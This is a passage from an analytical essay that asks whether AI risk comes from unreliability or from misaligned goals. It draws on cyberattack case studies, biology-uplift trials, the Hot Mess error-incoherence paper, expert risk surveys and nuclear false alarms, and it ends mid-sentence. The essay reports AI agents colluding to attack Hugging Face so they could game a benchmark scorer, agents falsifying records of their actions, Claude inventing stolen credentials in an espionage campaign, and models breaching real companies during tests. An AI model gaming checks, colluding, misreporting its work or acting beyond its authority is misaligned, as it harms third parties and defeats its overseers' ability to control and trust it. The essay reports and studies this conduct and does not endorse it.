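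The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. This claim matters most for Marcus's worry about criminals, but it has less public evidence than the claims about speed. The best-documented users were already skilled. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used it to speed up their existing work, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into American telephone companies before ARTEX existed.

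iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. If the seven turn out to have had little training, the case will be strong evidence for the FBI's claim. In a separate attack on South Korean banks, someone combined ARTEX with Claude Code and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

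### How many ConnectWise customers the attackers reached

The largest attack linked to ARTEX began with ConnectWise, which sells software to firms that run other companies' computer systems. Its Cloud Backup service had standing permission to enter customers' Microsoft 365 environments. In October 2026, a group that Microsoft tracks as Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state stole the service's credentials and used them against those customers.

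Accounts of the attack's scale conflict. The FBI's notice describes a compromise that "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants. Microsoft, which investigated the attack, wrote that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to" that many, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). An FBI statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026) also refers to "attempted authentication". The figure is therefore a count of customers targeted, not of break-ins, though the notice's wording might mean that the stolen credentials could have given access to every tenant.

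Nobody has published a full count of break-ins. The security firm Huntress found sign-in activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 tenants, and the sign-ins succeeded at more than 300 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The true number could be higher, since Huntress may not have seen every victim. Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean the attackers looked at or took data. But at many organisations the attackers gained high-level access designed to survive a clean-up, according to CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*.

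The AI's contribution is harder to judge. In the days before the ConnectWise attack became public, the group's automated password guessing made more than 151,000 attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations. Every attempt failed, and almost 98% hit locked accounts. The attackers instead got into customers' systems with the stolen credentials, and it isn't known how they stole them.

Huntress also noticed that the attackers went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested an ordinary script working down a list. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* says its data is consistent with Microsoft's account that AI was involved, but describes the attack as scripts steered by a person. An older program could have done much of the scripts' work, so the 300 or more successful sign-ins can't all be counted as uplift from AI.

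The attack does support Marcus's premise about access. ConnectWise's customers had given one outside service permission to enter their systems, so anyone who held its credentials could enter them too. Once inside, an attacker didn't need to be especially clever to do damage. Huntress saw one of the stolen applications give itself the most powerful administrator role in a customer's system.

### Claude's false reports

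The AI's own mistakes are easier to see in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The attackers, whom Anthropic called GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important decisions.

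Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It claimed to have obtained login details, but they didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

False passwords are probably a modest obstacle, because an attacker can check a stolen password by trying it. Suppose Claude reports 100 passwords and 80 are false. If each takes ten seconds to test, the attacker can find the 20 real ones in under 17 minutes, and another program could do the testing. Invented results would delay an attacker much more if checking a claim took a month.

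Anthropic later gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers had used only about as many techniques as groups it rated as medium risk. It attributed the higher score to how the attackers had used an agent to link the stages of the attack. If that is right, good scaffolding can partly make up for a model's limits. However, Anthropic is the main source for what happened, and it had an embarrassing incident to explain and an interest in showing that it could catch such attackers.

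Anthropic could also ban the attackers' accounts. No company can do that to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run on their own computers. The DeepSeek attacker with 460 targets used open-weight models, so companies may be losing the ability to cut off access for attacks where a cheap model is good enough.

### A laboratory trial with novices

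The best evidence about biology comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five laboratory tasks that stand in for work involved in producing a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the whole workflow.

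In the AI group, four people (5.2%) completed the work, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish the work.

The trial had only nine completions, though, so it could easily have missed a real effect. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% range from about a fifth to nearly three times as many completions with AI as without AI. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected it no more than about 30% of the time.

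The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI could have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

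The five-step example shows why a factor of 1.4 might matter. If three tasks all had to succeed and the gains were independent, it would multiply completions by about 2.7. In the trial, however, fewer people completed the workflow with AI than without it. The estimate is a reasonable argument for running a larger trial, but it's too uncertain for predicting what a malicious novice could do.

Written and computer-based tests give a much more worrying result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had also been given. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't contradict each other. A plausible explanation for the difference is that AI can supply knowledge much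 more easily than the manual skill and judgement a beginner needs in a laboratory.

No trial of novices doing laboratory work with 2026 models appears to have been published. Models have improved a great deal since the mid-2025 trial, and people have become more practised at using them, so its results may understate the help available now. But better models may still be little help to someone who can't see, and so can't describe, what has gone wrong in a dish of cells.

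### Comparison with ordinary search

Uplift has to be measured against what people could do without AI, which is why Hong and colleagues gave both groups internet access. Nobody knows what ARTEX's users would have achieved over the same months with older software. Password guessing, for example, was already highly automated.

The speed of the ARTEX intrusions doesn't prove that AI made the attackers more dangerous either. A skilled team with good scripts can also get into a badly defended system quickly, and the three-hour figure describes the fastest cases. Researchers could learn more by having teams of similar skill attack the same practice network, some with AI and the rest with only conventional tools, and comparing how many succeed and how long they take. They would need to include beginners, because the FBI's claim is about people with minimal expertise.

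### Whether skilled users gain most

Someone who knows a field can ask better questions and spot wrong answers, so errors should hinder experts less than novices. An early study by OpenAI, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), slightly supports this. It gave 50 biology experts and 50 students written tasks, with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

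Experienced hackers do use AI. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss, describes how Google found government-backed hackers using its Gemini model. Iranian groups, for instance, used it to research weaknesses, write code and translate. The memo also describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to pass hiring tests and do technical work at Fortune 500 companies. If they couldn't have done those jobs themselves, AI made up for skill they lacked.

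Even if each expert gains more than each novice, novices could account for much of the extra harm because there are so many more of them. In an invented example, 1,000 skilled attackers each make ten attempts a year and succeed at 20% of them. If AI lets them make twice as many attempts, their successes rise from 2,000 to 4,000. Suppose also that 100,000 novices each make one attempt, with the chances of success from the five-step plan. Partial help raises their successes from about 240 to 1,940, an increase of about 1,700, compared with 2,000 for the experts. The experts would probably choose more valuable targets, though.

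Presumably, very few people both want to cause mass death and have the training to carry out a biological attack. Help that gave novices real laboratory ability would therefore matter more than help that saved an expert some time.

### Help for defenders

Defenders can run ARTEX on their own systems, as its developer intended, and fix the flaws it finds. They also benefit because an attack must succeed at all five steps. If they make each step a fifth less likely to succeed, only about a third as many attacks will work. In the example, this would cut the AI-assisted attacker's chance of success from 1.9% to 0.6% per attempt, which is still more than double the original 0.24%. The experts quoted by IANS recommend this kind of layered protection, along with tighter control over logins and over which systems are exposed to the internet.

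The organisations with the weakest defences may not use AI to improve them. Large companies tend to protect their main websites well, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, ARTEX is particularly effective against systems that get less attention, such as suppliers' portals, old services and tools for employees. Attackers can reach a better-protected company through its supplier, as they did with ConnectWise's customers. So a company's own use of AI may not protect it from an attack through a business it trusts.

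Defenders also have to act on what AI finds. An FBI official told CyberScoop (*FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*) that people now discover flaws so quickly that organisations have to install fixes more often. An attacker can try a newly found weakness immediately and lose very little if it doesn't work, but a hospital has to make sure that the fix won't break anything. Hurried fixes may already have caused some outages. Failure therefore often harms the defender more than the attacker, even when both use the same model.

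### Whether these models still count as unreliable

Someone could accept that AI helps attackers but object that the models in recent attacks aren't mediocre. A system that can break into a company in three hours is very competent in at least one area, which fits Transformer's argument about narrow superhuman skill better than Marcus's.

The attackers' low success rates don't answer this objection, because an attack can fail without the AI making a mistake. Even a flawless hacker would fail against a system with no weakness to exploit. Better evidence is that GTG-1002's operators had to deal with login details Claude had made up. The password guessing in October also looks like poor judgement, since a careful intruder would not have made thousands of guesses a minute at mostly locked accounts, but the operators may have chosen to do that themselves.

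The models that attackers favour aren't always the most capable ones. According to Open Source For You, FBI official Todd Hemmen warned that less capable models can find and exploit flaws in ways similar to Anthropic's Mythos. The publication also describes a very small model that ran on a laptop and found real flaws in widely used kinds of software within four minutes. It is hard to say how useful this would be to an attacker without knowing how many false alarms the model raised and how serious the flaws were.

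The systems used in the recent attacks are probably best described as fairly competent but still unreliable. Such systems are bad for a company that lets them work freely on its own records, but they can suit an attacker who keeps what works and discards the rest.

Better reliability would reduce accidents but make attacks more likely to succeed. An agent that makes fewer mistakes is less likely to delete its user's database, but more useful to someone trying to break into it. If AI raised the chance of success to 90% at each of the plan's five steps, the attack would work 59% of the time, and an attacker with only two attempts would probably succeed.

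## Whether the failures are random errors or the pursuit of a wrong goal

The two arguments about danger predict different patterns of failure. If language models are unreliable by nature, as Marcus thinks, their failures should be random. An agent given the same task repeatedly would fail in different ways and often succeed. If the classical argument already applies to current systems, their failures should tend towards the same outcome, because a system with a goal its makers didn't intend would keep pursuing it.

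### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way of separating consistent errors from scattered ones. Bias, in this sense, is the distance between a system's average answer and the right answer. Variance is how widely its answers spread around their own average. If errors are squared, the two parts add up exactly:

*average squared error = bias² + variance*

Suppose three models each answer the same question four times, and the right answer is 100.

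| | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Model B | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Model C | 97, 97, 101, 101 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Models A and B have the same average error, but A is wrong in the same way every time, while B's errors vary between attempts. Model C is far more accurate than either, and most of its remaining error is variance.

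### What the Hot Mess paper measured

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to ask how very capable AI will fail. They call the last column of the table "error-incoherence". In their view, an AI whose errors are mostly bias looks like it is steadily pursuing a wrong goal, while one whose errors are mostly variance looks like a "hot mess" that isn't pursuing anything.

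They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

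Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so they also compared each model's attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual from those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly more incoherent. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the incoherence, since some questions may have more wrong answers that a model can defend at length.

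In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions but somewhat more scattered on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. A model can improve and still become more incoherent if its bias falls faster than its variance. For example, if bias² falls from 50 to 10 while variance falls from 50 to 30, the total error drops from 100 to 40, but the share from variance rises from 50% to 75%.

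The same thing happened in an artificial task, in which Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, the models' ability to identify the lowest point improved faster than their ability to reach it steadily.

Averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts. Averaging ten answers would reduce model B's variance from 100 to 10, but model A would still be wrong by ten. An agent can't average repeated attempts at an action such as deleting a database, so averaging suits questions better than actions.

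Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about their paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to make up most of the error as models improve, because a more capable model gets better at whatever training rewarded.

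### Where the idea came from

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, had proposed the "hot mess theory" three years earlier (Sohl-Dickstein 2023). He thought the classical argument relied on a hidden assumption that a superintelligent system would also be "supercoherent", pursuing one well-defined goal much more consistently than any person or institution does. He observed that people are the smartest creatures, yet they constantly change their goals and sabotage themselves.

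He tested this with a small survey. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Among living creatures, institutions and AI models alike, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and acknowledged its weaknesses. The volunteers were scientists he knew, and they disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken plans they couldn't follow for a lack of plans. A crow, for example, might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand less of its behavior.

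A less coherent system isn't necessarily less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective ability is roughly its raw ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. If raw ability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent share falls from 80% to 30%, effective ability still rises from 8 to 30.

He also thought that an incoherent system was less likely to surprise people, because its incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, by contrast, a system seems cooperative until it is strong enough to stop cooperating.

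### What the critics say

A forum user called RobertM published the most detailed criticism, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He mainly objects to the word "incoherence", which suggests confusion in ordinary English. In the paper it means the share of a model's error that is random, and it does not measure how much error there is. A superhuman system that almost never failed could therefore score as highly incoherent if its few failures were scattered, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would score as perfectly coherent.

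RobertM also thinks the paper emphasises the results that support its argument. He says that in most of the experiments on model size, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

His objection about goals is the most important. A small model that misses its target because it lacks the ability to hit it is biased in the statistical sense, but it isn't pursuing a different goal. The experiments therefore can't show how a system with a wrong goal would behave. RobertM adds that the paper barely discusses AI that hides its goals, which might look friendly and merely error-prone during tests.

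One of the paper's authors replied to the post and agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", although the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses the old term. The revised blog post keeps the comparison with industrial accidents but calls the results "a piece of evidence" for it.

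A commenter gave a better argument for the paper's relevance. An AI that was very good at reaching goals but had the wrong one would usually know the best way to reach it and take that way every time, so its failures would be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that an AI is not of this kind, though the commenter thought the evidence from these experiments was extremely weak.

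That seems about right. The finding about long tasks is useful to anyone who leaves an agent to work alone, and it fits the Princeton team's result that agents often fail at tasks they have already solved. But it is weak evidence about whether models pursue wrong goals. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a physics question probably has a misconception about physics rather than a wrong goal.

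Varied actions can also serve a single goal. Suppose a burglar tries a different window of the same house every night. A record of the windows would show a lot of variance, even though he always targets the same house. Another commenter made a similar point about games in which the best strategy is to play unpredictably. Whether an agent's failures look consistent therefore depends on whether we compare its actions or the goals those actions serve.

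### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why this distinction matters. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's developers hadn't intended.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

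Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had discovered how to produce the required proof without doing the tasks. But because of a paper they had read about the benchmark, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the proof. OpenAI had at first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder.

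Hundreds of agents broke into another company to get around a check they assumed existed. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never included it, so the agents could have submitted the proof they already had and passed.

Much of the work was skilled. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing but would give the group information. The group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, such as collecting information about the scorer from agents that had already submitted their work.

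Some agents also made smaller mistakes, such as crashing their own machines or losing the use of their tools. The agents as a group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied.

Much of the access these agents used was unintended. A shared internal service didn't isolate its users from one another, and working login details for Hugging Face were exposed on the internet. PocketOS's agent had found a single key in a file, but these agents spent days searching for ways to gain access and shared what they found.

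### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, counts six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how often Claude would attack a real company if it could, because in most runs it may never have come across one.

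Fortune (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of their testing environment. But *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the incident on internet access left on through a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, and said the models had not deliberately tried to escape. By that account, the incident was quite unlike OpenAI's, though Anthropic is describing its own failure and has an interest in the milder explanation.

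The models needed skill to get into the organisations' systems, but Anthropic had asked them to hack. Their first mistake was about the target, since the tests were supposed to involve only fictional organisations. It was similar to the mistake of a soldier who fires live ammunition in an exercise because someone loaded the wrong rounds.

*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models involved, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype, each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. A model that stops at that point has only been mistaken about where it is. If it recognises the evidence and carries on, its failure is acting without authority, and a better-configured test would only have hidden the problem.

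### Ten runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 15%.

A rate like this fits either argument. If testers ran ten tasks about 12 times each, the ten bad runs might be spread evenly, with one in each task. The agent would then seem to overstep more or less at random. Or all ten might come from one task, in which case the agent would overstep nearly every time in one kind of situation and never in the others. (The split into ten tasks is invented.)

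The same question applies to OpenAI's later test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authority 48% of the time. It could have had about an even chance of doing so on every task, or it could have done so almost every time on half the tasks and almost never on the rest.

### The classical reading

Someone who accepts the classical argument can find much of it in the Hugging Face attack. The agents worked for days towards a goal that OpenAI didn't intend, which was to get a passing score by any available means. They entered Hugging Face's systems only because information and access would help them reach that goal, which is what Bostrom means by instrumental convergence. They treated barriers as problems to solve, as Omohundro had predicted.

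The agents also behaved consistently, with more than 90% of the 533 that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack quickly joining in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. Agents also researched ways to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications.

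But these agents were very different from the adversary in the classical argument. Their aim was narrow and close to the one OpenAI had given them. They falsified records to fool the scorer, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, according to a separate summary by Greenblatt (2026). Some deliberately ended their own runs to help the group. This is weak evidence against the classical argument, which expects a system to protect itself only when that serves its goal. The group's success may have mattered more to these agents than continuing their own runs.

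### The accident reading

The attack also looks like the kind of accident Perrow described. It needed impossible tasks, weak isolation, a false assumption about the scorer and exposed login details, and it might well not have happened if any one of these had been missing. The false assumption spread from agent to agent because none of them could check it against the real scorer, much as made-up numbers persisted in Singh and Pawar's chain of financial analysts.

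The high rate of participation is less striking on this reading. Most of the agents ran on the same internal model and read the same messages, so their decisions were hardly independent. If one early agent had correctly guessed that the scorer made no such check and convinced the rest, they might all have submitted their shortcuts and left Hugging Face alone.

However, this accident in OpenAI's set-up differs from the kind the Hot Mess paper predicts. In the paper's hypothetical example, a power plant melts down because the AI loses track of what it is doing, whereas these agents kept at their project for days. The paper's exception for badly chosen training goals may fit the attack better than its main claim. A developer that rewards a model for passing tests may teach it to value passing them more than doing the work.

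That explanation is plausible but unproven. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also chose the dates they covered and could remove confidential details, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had to rely on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read most of the records.

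### Competent, but unreliable about authority

These systems can fairly be described as competent at tasks but unreliable at staying within what the people in charge have allowed them to do. Neither argument alone describes that combination. Marcus's argument explains why a false belief and some careless permissions could lead to a break-in, but it gives little reason to expect hundreds of agents to organise one. The classical argument explains the agents' persistence, but the adversary it describes would probably not have attacked a company for no benefit.

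The two arguments are closer here than they first appear, because the attack depended on both skill and error. The agents would have had no reason to attack without their false belief, and they would have been stuck if they had been less capable. The Anthropic incidents also combined skill and error, but people made the error in the set-up.

"Unreliable" may be too mild a word for agents that overstep their authority. If they do it at random, the problem resembles the other errors in this literature, but if they do it every time a task is impossible and a shortcut is available, they are predictably doing the wrong thing. Researchers could tell which is happening by putting the same agent in the same situation many times and recording both its actions and what goal they serve. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't let them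 run it and said its own researchers had no access to it either.

Whether the failures are random errors or the pursuit of a wrong goal affects which safeguards will work. If agents overstep at random, a company can have several other agents approve any unusual action, since they will rarely all make the same mistake. If copies of one model err in the same situations, the extra approvals add little protection. At Hugging Face, agents that could have refused to help each other mostly joined in, so a company would be unwise to rely on copies of one model to stop each other from overstepping.

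## Whether unreliable systems could cause a catastrophe

None of the failures described so far killed large numbers of people or left a country unable to recover. Whether unreliable AI could cause a catastrophe depends partly on which of three levels of harm counts as one.

Many separate losses can add up to large total harm, as when MiDAS wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, one at a time. A catastrophe is a single event, or connected chain of events, that does enormous damage before anyone can learn from it. An existential outcome is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and the permanent loss of people's influence over the future, even if they survive and live comfortably.

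Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, but they happen separately and do not form a single catastrophe. One event that killed a million people would be a catastrophe, but about 99.99% of the world's population would survive it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone arguing that a catastrophe would lead to extinction has to explain why scattered populations living in very different circumstances would all fail to adapt.

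There is clear evidence of harm at the first level, at least from simple programs like MiDAS. The nearest example of the second level may be an ordinary software error. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals and airlines. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the crash cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. Most of the computers were working again within days.

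### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists to compare 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The risk closest to Marcus's worry was "lack of capability or robustness", meaning that AI fails to perform reliably when conditions vary.

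Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. The question, which MIT FutureTech has published, was how likely a given risk was to cause each of five levels of harm if organisations and governments took no extra AI-specific precautions. Experts answered by dividing 100 points among the levels. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

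The table compares four of the risks. Average severity is on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The 17% and the ranges follow from other figures in the study.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | The same, with practical and affordable precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
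| AI pursuing its own goals | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Outside the top five | Above 5% | 5% to 10% |

Experts gave dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the joint highest average severity. Lack of capability or robustness was in neither the top five for severity nor the five risks that experts most often named as a main concern. But the difference in catastrophic risk between unreliable AI and AI with its own goals may be small once people take practical precautions, since the experts gave AI with its own goals only a 9% chance of catastrophe in that case.

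The ranking can't settle the argument between Marcus and the classical view, because the categories overlap. "False or misleading information", which ranked in the top five, includes falsehoods that AI spreads by accident, a kind of unreliability. The study's definition of dangerous capabilities also includes harm from a failure in the AI. One expert's example of AI pursuing its own goals was a coding agent that deleted part of a live database, much as PocketOS's agent did. The expert wrote that the same failure in an aviation authority's passenger records would cause mayhem.

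The survey also does not separate large total harm from single catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues planned to set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion every year. Experts could therefore reach the new threshold by adding up five years of separate losses. A $100 billion loss is also far from an existential outcome.

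The percentages may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though they were asked about much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people.

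One expert thought fragile AI could cause a catastrophe if it supported critical infrastructure or defence systems that had no fallback. Nuclear weapons are the obvious test case, because armed forces have relied on fallible warning systems for decades.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a Soviet bunker south of Moscow that received signals from early-warning satellites. An alarm reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Over the next few minutes, the system reported four more and rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were terrible, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

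Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, though he said years later that he had been far from certain. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which could detect missiles only once they had risen above the horizon, later found nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

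It helped that Petrov knew the machine's weaknesses, that a second kind of sensor could contradict the first, and that several people had to act before an alarm could lead to a launch. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning if he had passed it on, so nobody can say how close the world came to war.

The episode supports Marcus's point about access, because a system that could not tell clouds from missiles might have contributed to millions of deaths. It also shows how much depends on the people who check the system. To use invented numbers, if a convincing false alarm occurred once every ten years and people rejected 99% of them, a mistaken launch would happen about once in 1,000 years. If officers came to trust an AI adviser and rejected only 90%, it would happen about once a century. If the AI also made false alarms ten times rarer,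 the rate would return to about once in 1,000 years.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out the simplest route to disaster, in which an AI decides to launch, but an AI system could still give a bad recommendation to someone with a few minutes to decide. A person who sees an apparent attack only through an AI's summary may have no separate source to check it against, as Stanislav Petrov had with ground radar during the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

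### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a main reason was that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough for this job and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making fully autonomous weapons more reliable.

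The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each attack. When Anthropic held to its position, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

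The Pentagon has a reasonable point about who should make military decisions, since voters can't remove the head of an AI company. But who makes those decisions doesn't affect whether Amodei's claim about reliability is true. His claim is also more credible because he was arguing against a use of his own company's product.

His argument is close to Marcus's and quite unlike the classical one. If the problem with autonomous weapons is that they make mistakes, then the weapons will eventually become acceptable as models improve. But on the classical view, giving weapons to a much more capable model could be worse than giving them to Claude.

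One autonomous drone that misidentifies its target could kill dozens of people, which is far below a million deaths. Correlated errors could make the harm much larger. If 10,000 drones run the same model and encounter the same misleading pattern, such as a uniform that looks like the enemy's, they could all attack the wrong people before a commander understands what is happening. The damage would still end when the weapons ran out, unless another country mistook the error for a deliberate attack and responded.

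### Models in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how models handle escalation in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way to its opponent.

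These results are alarming, but they aren't good evidence that unreliability would cause a nuclear war. The models planned ahead, bluffed and tried to predict their opponents' moves, so most of their escalation seems to have been deliberate. It may have reflected poor judgement, or it may have been a sensible way to play a game in which nobody dies. Payne also didn't compare the models with human players, who sometimes use nuclear weapons in war games too.

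Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth studied reliability more directly in 2024. They repeatedly asked several language models for written advice in a simulated military crisis and found that the recommendations often differed in substance from one attempt to the next. This inconsistency could help a commander who asked twice, because getting different answers would be a reason to distrust both. Asking again would not expose the problem if a model gave the same bad advice every time.

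The other way unreliable systems could contribute to mass deaths from weapons is by helping attackers, though the laboratory trial described earlier was too small to show how much AI helps novices.

### Harm that accumulates

A catastrophe doesn't have to begin with a weapon or a single terrible decision. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, roughly like this:

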